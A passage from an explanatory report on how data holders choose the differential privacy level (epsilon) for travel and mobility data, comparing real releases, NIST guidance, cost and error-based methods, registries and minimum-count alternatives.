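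However, the guarantee covers only one day, while the European draft compares the results with and without all of a person's data. After 30 daily tables, a car driven every day has a total ε of 30 under simple composition. Protecting the whole month at ε = 1 would take Laplace noise of scale 120, which is twice the count in the busy central zone and would make quarter-hour counts useless for this fleet. Relying on the daily guarantee instead means arguing that no realistic attacker could exploit 30 days of small privacy losses. European law permits that argument, but no regulator or court has yet said at which ε it succeeds.

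The city could avoid much of the problem by asking only for an average weekday profile, published once for the month, which is enough for most planning questions. Suppose the carmaker adds up 20 weekdays before adding noise, and protects each car's whole contribution of up to 80 trips at ε = 1. The noise then has a scale of 80 on a monthly total of 1,200 trips in the busy cell. The error is again about 7%, but the guarantee now covers all 20 weekdays. In China, the carmaker would still have to check whether this averaged table counts as important data before showing it to a parent company abroad.

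## How have data holders set the level of protection, and how should it be chosen?

No major data protection law sets a value of ε, so data holders have chosen their own. The best-documented releases of travel data use values between 2 and 8.6. These values are hard to compare because some cover a single trip, while others cover a person's day or all of a person's records.

### What real releases have used

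The table compares five releases. The figures in the first and third rows come mainly from *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by Ted. OnTheMap shows where US workers live and work, and the Google and Meta data show how movement changed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Release | Mechanism | Unit of privacy | ε | Contribution bound | Smallest area and period | Still running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
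| OnTheMap, US Census Bureau (2008) | Synthetic commutes | Person | 8.6 | Not listed | Census block, one year | Yes |
| Opal tickets, Sydney (2017) | Laplace noise, then a threshold | Trip | 8 | None | Station or postcode, 15 minutes | One-off release |
| Google COVID-19 reports (2020) | Laplace noise | Person-day | 2.64 | Six metrics a day | County, one day | Ended October 2022 |
| Meta Movement Range Maps (2020) | Laplace noise | Person-day | 2 | 200 map tiles a day | County, one day | Unclear |
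| Finnish passenger counts (by 2024) | Noise in live counts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, live | Unclear |

The ε values in the table cover different amounts of data, so the largest doesn't necessarily mean the weakest protection. OnTheMap's 8.6 covers everything about a worker in the dataset, while Google's 2.64 covers only one day. Under simple composition, Google's total reaches 79 after 30 days. In *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, Nitin Kohli, Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock put the total at 805 after 305 days.

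Ted warns against ranking releases by such conversions. A release with ε = 0.2 for each day protects any single day better than a release with ε = 3 for each month, but it protects the whole month less well, because the daily values add up to 6 over 30 days.

Google stopped updating its mobility reports on 15 October 2022, according to *See how your community moved differently due to COVID-19*, but the old data remain public. Ending a release prevents further privacy loss but does not reverse the loss from data already published.

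Herdağdelen, Dow and colleagues (2020), who designed Meta's method, describe it in *Protecting privacy in Facebook mobility data during the COVID-19 response*. Meta divided the map into tiles about 600 metres wide and counted how many tiles each person visited in a day, capping each person's count at 200. It then added Laplace noise of scale 200 to the total for each region and divided by the number of people there. It left out regions with fewer than 300 people.

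In a region with 300 people, this noise changes the average number of tiles per person by about 0.7, which matters if people visit ten tiles on average. With 20,000 people, the error is 0.01. Meta also published the share of people who stayed within one tile all day. One person can change the number who stayed by only one, so the error in the share is about 0.3 percentage points even in the smallest regions.

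Meta's stated guarantee doesn't hold exactly. Herdağdelen and colleagues allow the noise to be smaller if nobody reached 200 tiles, so the amount of noise depends on the most active person in the data. They also divide by the exact number of people, and Ted notes that the 300-person rule doesn't appear to be private. These gaps probably reveal little about anyone in a county-sized region, but they would be riskier in a small zone.

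The Sydney release covered two weeks of smart-card trips. *Differentially Private Release of Public Transport Data* (Asghar, Tyler and Kaafar, 2017) describes the six tables made for each day and mode of transport. Four gave the times or places at which passengers tapped on or off, each with ε = 1. The other two combined time with place, each with ε = 2, so the six tables had a total ε of 8. The algorithm deleted any combination of time and place whose noisy count was below about 18.

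Asghar and colleagues acknowledge that an ε of 8 is higher than usual. They consider it reasonable because they removed card numbers and separated the tables by day and mode, leaving no obvious link between one person's trips. This argument is hard to reconcile with their reason for choosing differential privacy, which was that removing identifiers may fail against new attacks. At 8 per trip, a commuter who made 20 trips in the two weeks has a total ε of 160.

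The design of the tables limited planners more than the noise did. No table links where a trip began to where it ended, so nobody can build an origin-destination matrix from the data.

More recent examples disclose less. Trufi Association's *Privacy-safe Passenger Counting without vendor lock-in* (2026) describes the Finnish system as open-source software that applies differential privacy to live passenger counts for trip planners, but gives no ε. Ted also lists the location data company Spectus's dashboard of movement during Hurricane Irma, with a total ε of 10 but no unit of privacy. *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes a newer prototype that lets passengers report their bus trips and publishes noisy estimates of crowding by hour. Its developers tested it on synthetic data.

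### What NIST's guidelines recommend

The closest thing to official advice comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the 2023 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226), Near and Darais wrote that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Every stated ε in the table is above 1. Near and Darais noted that many organisations use values between 1 and 20, and that the larger values don't always protect people in practice. They called the choice of ε an open research question.

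The draft presents a privacy guarantee as a pyramid with ε and the unit of privacy at the top. Below them are the algorithm, its errors and biases, and the correctness of the software. The lowest layers include data security and the question of whether the holder should have collected the data at all. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so a small ε offers no protection if a hacker steals the raw trip data.

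NIST published the final version of its differential privacy guidelines in March 2025. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that they advise data holders to document ε, δ and their reasons for choosing those values. The guidelines leave the choice to the holders, and Gary Howarth, a co-author, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". A city can use the guidelines to work out what to ask a carmaker, but they don't specify which values of ε and δ it should accept.

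### Putting a price on error and privacy loss

In 2019, the economists John Abowd and Ian Schmutte argued that a statistical agency should keep adding privacy protection until the accuracy lost from the next small increase would harm society as much as the extra protection would benefit it.

A simple version shows how this works. Suppose noise causes an average error of 1/ε trips in each cell of a table. Each trip of average error costs the city V dollars in worse decisions, and each of the N people in the data would want p dollars for every unit of ε. The total cost is

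V / ε + p × N × ε,

which is lowest at

ε = √(V / (p × N)).

With V = $50,000, 100,000 people and p = $0.50, the best ε is 1. If people want $50 instead, the best ε is 0.1. Because ε varies with the inverse square root of p, a hundredfold disagreement about the price changes ε only tenfold.

V and p are hard to estimate. Few people could say what a unit of ε is worth to them, and Abowd and Schmutte concluded that better estimates of what people would pay for privacy and accuracy were needed. The model also adds everyone's costs together, so a large benefit for bus passengers can justify exposing a few people with unusual trips.

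*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) starts from those differences between people. Its risk indicator shows how a given ε would affect the relative risk of each person in the dataset. The data holder states what pattern of risks it would accept, and an algorithm finds an ε that fits. In a user study, the indicator helped data holders choose ε. A transport agency could use it to notice people whose risk an average would hide, such as a night-shift worker who boards alone at a quiet station.

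### Starting from the error a decision can tolerate

Kohli and colleagues suggest that policymakers first decide how much error they can accept, then choose the strongest privacy protection that keeps the error within that limit. They describe three ways to do this.

One way to choose ε is to simulate the decision at several values. An aid organisation that wants to pick the right three districts at least 90% of the time would use the smallest ε that achieves this. It should run the simulation on older data, because an ε chosen from the data it is about to publish can reveal something about those data.

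A quicker method is to set the standard deviation of the noise equal to the tolerated error. For a tolerated error of 10 trips, with each trip protected separately, this gives an ε of about 0.14, but nearly a quarter of the counts would be off by more than 10 trips.

The third method sets a confidence level. For 95% confidence, the smallest suitable ε is

ε = contribution bound × ln(20) / (tolerated error + 0.5).

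The extra half trip appears to allow for rounding. For a single trip and an error of 10, ε is about 0.285, twice the value from the quicker method.

Suppose a city has phone data on 600,000 trips each weekday and wants to add an express bus wherever at least 100 people an hour travel between two zones. It doesn't mind a wrong choice if the true number is between 80 and 120, so it can tolerate an error of 20 trips. It plans to publish one table averaged over 20 weekdays and keeps at most four trips per person per day.

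Each person can then add up to 80 trips to the total for all 20 days. An error of 20 trips in the average is an error of 400 in that total, so the city needs

ε = 80 × ln(20) / 400.5 ≈ 0.6.

This protects everything a person did on those 20 weekdays. If the city published 20 daily tables with the same tolerated error, each would need an ε of about 0.6, and the total would be about 12.

The error limits how fine the city's zones and time periods can be. If the city wants an error of 20 trips to be at most 20% of the average cell's count, the average cell must contain at least 100 trips, so the table can have at most 600,000 / 100 = 6,000 cells. The next table shows what this allows in a city of 400 square kilometres. Each row describes a different table the city could publish, and assumes it publishes no others.

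| What the city publishes | Most zones | Average zone size |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between zones, whole day | 77 | 5 km² |
| Trips between zones, every hour | 15 | 27 km² |
| Trips between zones, every 15 minutes | 7 | 57 km² |
| Trips starting in each zone, every hour | 250 | 1.6 km² |
| Trips starting in each zone, every 15 minutes | 62 | 6 km² |

Zones of 27 square kilometres are too large for planning a bus route. The city could instead publish only the busiest morning hour. If that hour has 60,000 trips, the same rule allows 600 cells, or 24 zones of about 17 square kilometres. Few people make more than one trip in that hour, so the city could also lower the cap from four trips a day to one. This cuts the noise to a quarter and allows 48 zones of about 8 square kilometres, with ε still at 0.6. Limiting the release to one hour therefore improves the detail more than a moderate increase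 in ε would.

The 95% confidence applies to each cell separately, so in a table with 6,000 cells, about 300 would be off by more than 20 trips. Noise alone would almost never make an empty route appear to carry 100 people, but planners should still check a promising route with a passenger survey before buying buses.

A weakness of this method is that the accuracy target determines how much privacy is left, however little. In the original example, an agency that insists on an error of one trip in every cell would need an ε of about 12. A holder can prevent this by setting a maximum ε for each person before it discusses accuracy. If the agency's target needs a higher ε, the agency has to accept larger zones, longer periods or a different kind of data.

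### Who should decide?

The data holder currently usually sets the level of protection, which is difficult even for holders with their own privacy specialists. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis based partly on work at a large technology company, lists choosing the parameters and the unit of privacy among the main practical obstacles to wider use of differential privacy.

A data holder knows its data but may not know how an error would affect bus passengers. A transport agency understands those effects better, but it benefits from accurate data and doesn't bear the loss of privacy. Kohli and colleagues call the choice of protection level a policy decision about the relative importance of privacy and accuracy, which is a reason to involve someone accountable to the public.

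A regulator could set one limit for every holder. Near and Darais hoped that their draft would lead to a standard and a certification scheme, so that people could trust a guarantee without understanding its details. But one limit may not suit both a county-wide average and a map of individual streets. The limit would also have to specify the unit of privacy and the period, or a holder could meet it by protecting only single trips.

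The people in the data usually have the least say in how it is protected, though they have the most to lose. In its comments on the NIST draft, the World Privacy Forum (2024) objected that people don't always knowingly "contribute" their data, since companies also sell, rent and trade personal information. A driver whose car reports its position may never have heard of the company that publishes the counts, and a small ε doesn't show that the driver agreed to the collection. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), in *Comment on "NIST SP 800-226"*, warned that organisations could use differential privacy to make questionable data practices look respectable.

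Letting each traveller choose an ε would give people direct control, but those who choose strong protection would count for less in the results. If they live mostly in certain neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods might get fewer buses. A more practical arrangement would have a public body set the maximum ε per person after consulting travellers, the agency state the error it can tolerate, and the data holder show that its method meets both limits.

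### Should holders publish ε?

Data holders can publish ε without weakening the guarantee of differential privacy. Analysts need to know the noise scale to calculate margins of error and correct for bias. The researchers in the New York epidemic study, described earlier, didn't know the scale of their supplier's noise.

Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" in 2019, after interviews with practitioners showed no consensus on how to choose ε. A working version went online in 2025. In *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) describe filling a prototype with 21 deployments and asking 16 practitioners to use it. The entries give ε, the unit of privacy, the reasons for each choice and the intended use of the data.

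The practitioners viewed deployments more favorably when they disclosed more. But they feared that adding an entry could invite scrutiny or trouble with regulators, which may explain why some companies mention differential privacy without giving numbers. They also saw a risk that popular but poor settings would become the standard. If most entries had an ε of 8, for example, a new data holder might choose 8 without asking whether that value suited its data.

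NIST proposed hosting the registry. Altman, Ayalde Gibbons and colleagues (2025) argue in *A community-driven differential privacy deployment registry* that it would help the industry agree on good practice. Howarth (2026) sets out a plan in *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* to launch it around August 2026, with an editorial board that would check that entries are complete but not judge the quality of the deployments. A city could use the registry to compare a carmaker's settings with those of others, but a listing would not certify them.

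There is a strong case for publishing ε, δ, the unit of privacy and the contribution bound, because an outsider can't assess the guarantee without them. Few travellers could make much use of these details, so a data holder could add a plain statement such as "this covers everything your car did in March".

### Alternatives when noise costs too much

Some questions don't require data about individuals. *Crowd-sensing commuting patterns using multi-source wireless data* (2023) describes sensors on Helsinki's commuter trains that count passengers as they get on and off. Like the wire loops that count vehicles on a road, these sensors don't record who is travelling. Such counts are often the best choice for timing signals or deciding how many carriages a train needs, but they can't show where people came from or went next. A count can still expose someone if only one passenger gets off the last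 train at a village station, so a live feed may need some noise.

The Helsinki researchers used data from travellers' phones to study whole trips. The transport authority gives each phone a new random identifier every day, so nobody can follow it from one day to the next. Deleting raw records soon after counting them also limits what a hacker or a court order could obtain. But daily identifiers still expose a phone's full trajectory for each day, and they make it impossible to limit how much data each phone contributes over a whole month.

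Minimum-count rules are simpler to explain than ε, but holders choose their thresholds largely by custom. Kohli and colleagues report that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses 15 for cancer statistics and that California's education department uses 10 for its own statistics. They suggest that a holder who combines a threshold with noise either keep the usual threshold or raise or lower it by one standard deviation of the noise. At ε = 0.3 per trip, the standard deviation is about 5, so a threshold of 10 could become 15 to keep small groups out of the table, or 5 to preserve more of the flows.

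Armenante and colleagues measured how much detail such a rule can remove. They used a week of GPS data from 3,320 residents of the Paris region, who made 81,291 trips between 44,011 small hexagons. Their algorithm deleted some rare trips and merged neighbouring hexagons until every remaining flow had at least ten trips, which left 29 origin zones and 29 destination zones.

The average flow in the result had about 130 trips, far more than the minimum of ten, because merging a zone to hide one small flow also makes all its other flows less detailed. Another method, Mondrian, kept the average flow at about 13 trips, but its zones can overlap, which makes it hard to total the trips to one district.

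The rule also affected men and women differently. Women's trips produced a matrix of 29 by 29 zones, but men's produced only 2 by 5, which is too coarse to compare how the two groups travel. The other algorithms showed much smaller differences between men and women, so the cause may be the algorithm rather than how men travel. Armenante and colleagues leave this question for later research.

A minimum count also needs a clear unit. Each survey participant represented about 2,700 residents on average. When the researchers set the minimum in residents rather than participants, one flow contained only four recorded trips. Ten trips may also come from one commuter, so a rule meant to protect people should count different travellers rather than trips.

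Adding noise might not have been much worse than the minimum-count rule at this level of detail. The participants made about 24 trips each that week. If a holder capped each person's trips at 25 and protected their whole week at ε = 1, the average error would be 25 trips, or about 19% of an average flow. The holder would have to choose the zones without using the exact counts, but it would get a formal privacy guarantee, which the minimum-count rule lacks.

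When researchers need full trajectories, a data holder can let approved people analyse them on a secure system and check the results before releasing them. Meta offered different levels of access during the pandemic. It gave maps to health researchers and aid organisations in April 2020, then applied a new differential privacy method to the movement data it released to the public in June.

Controlled access keeps the detail that noise would remove, but it relies on contracts, security and careful staff, and it doesn't suit open data. AI models trained on the data can memorise trajectories, so the data holder should require DP-SGD or test each model for memorisation before it leaves the secure system.
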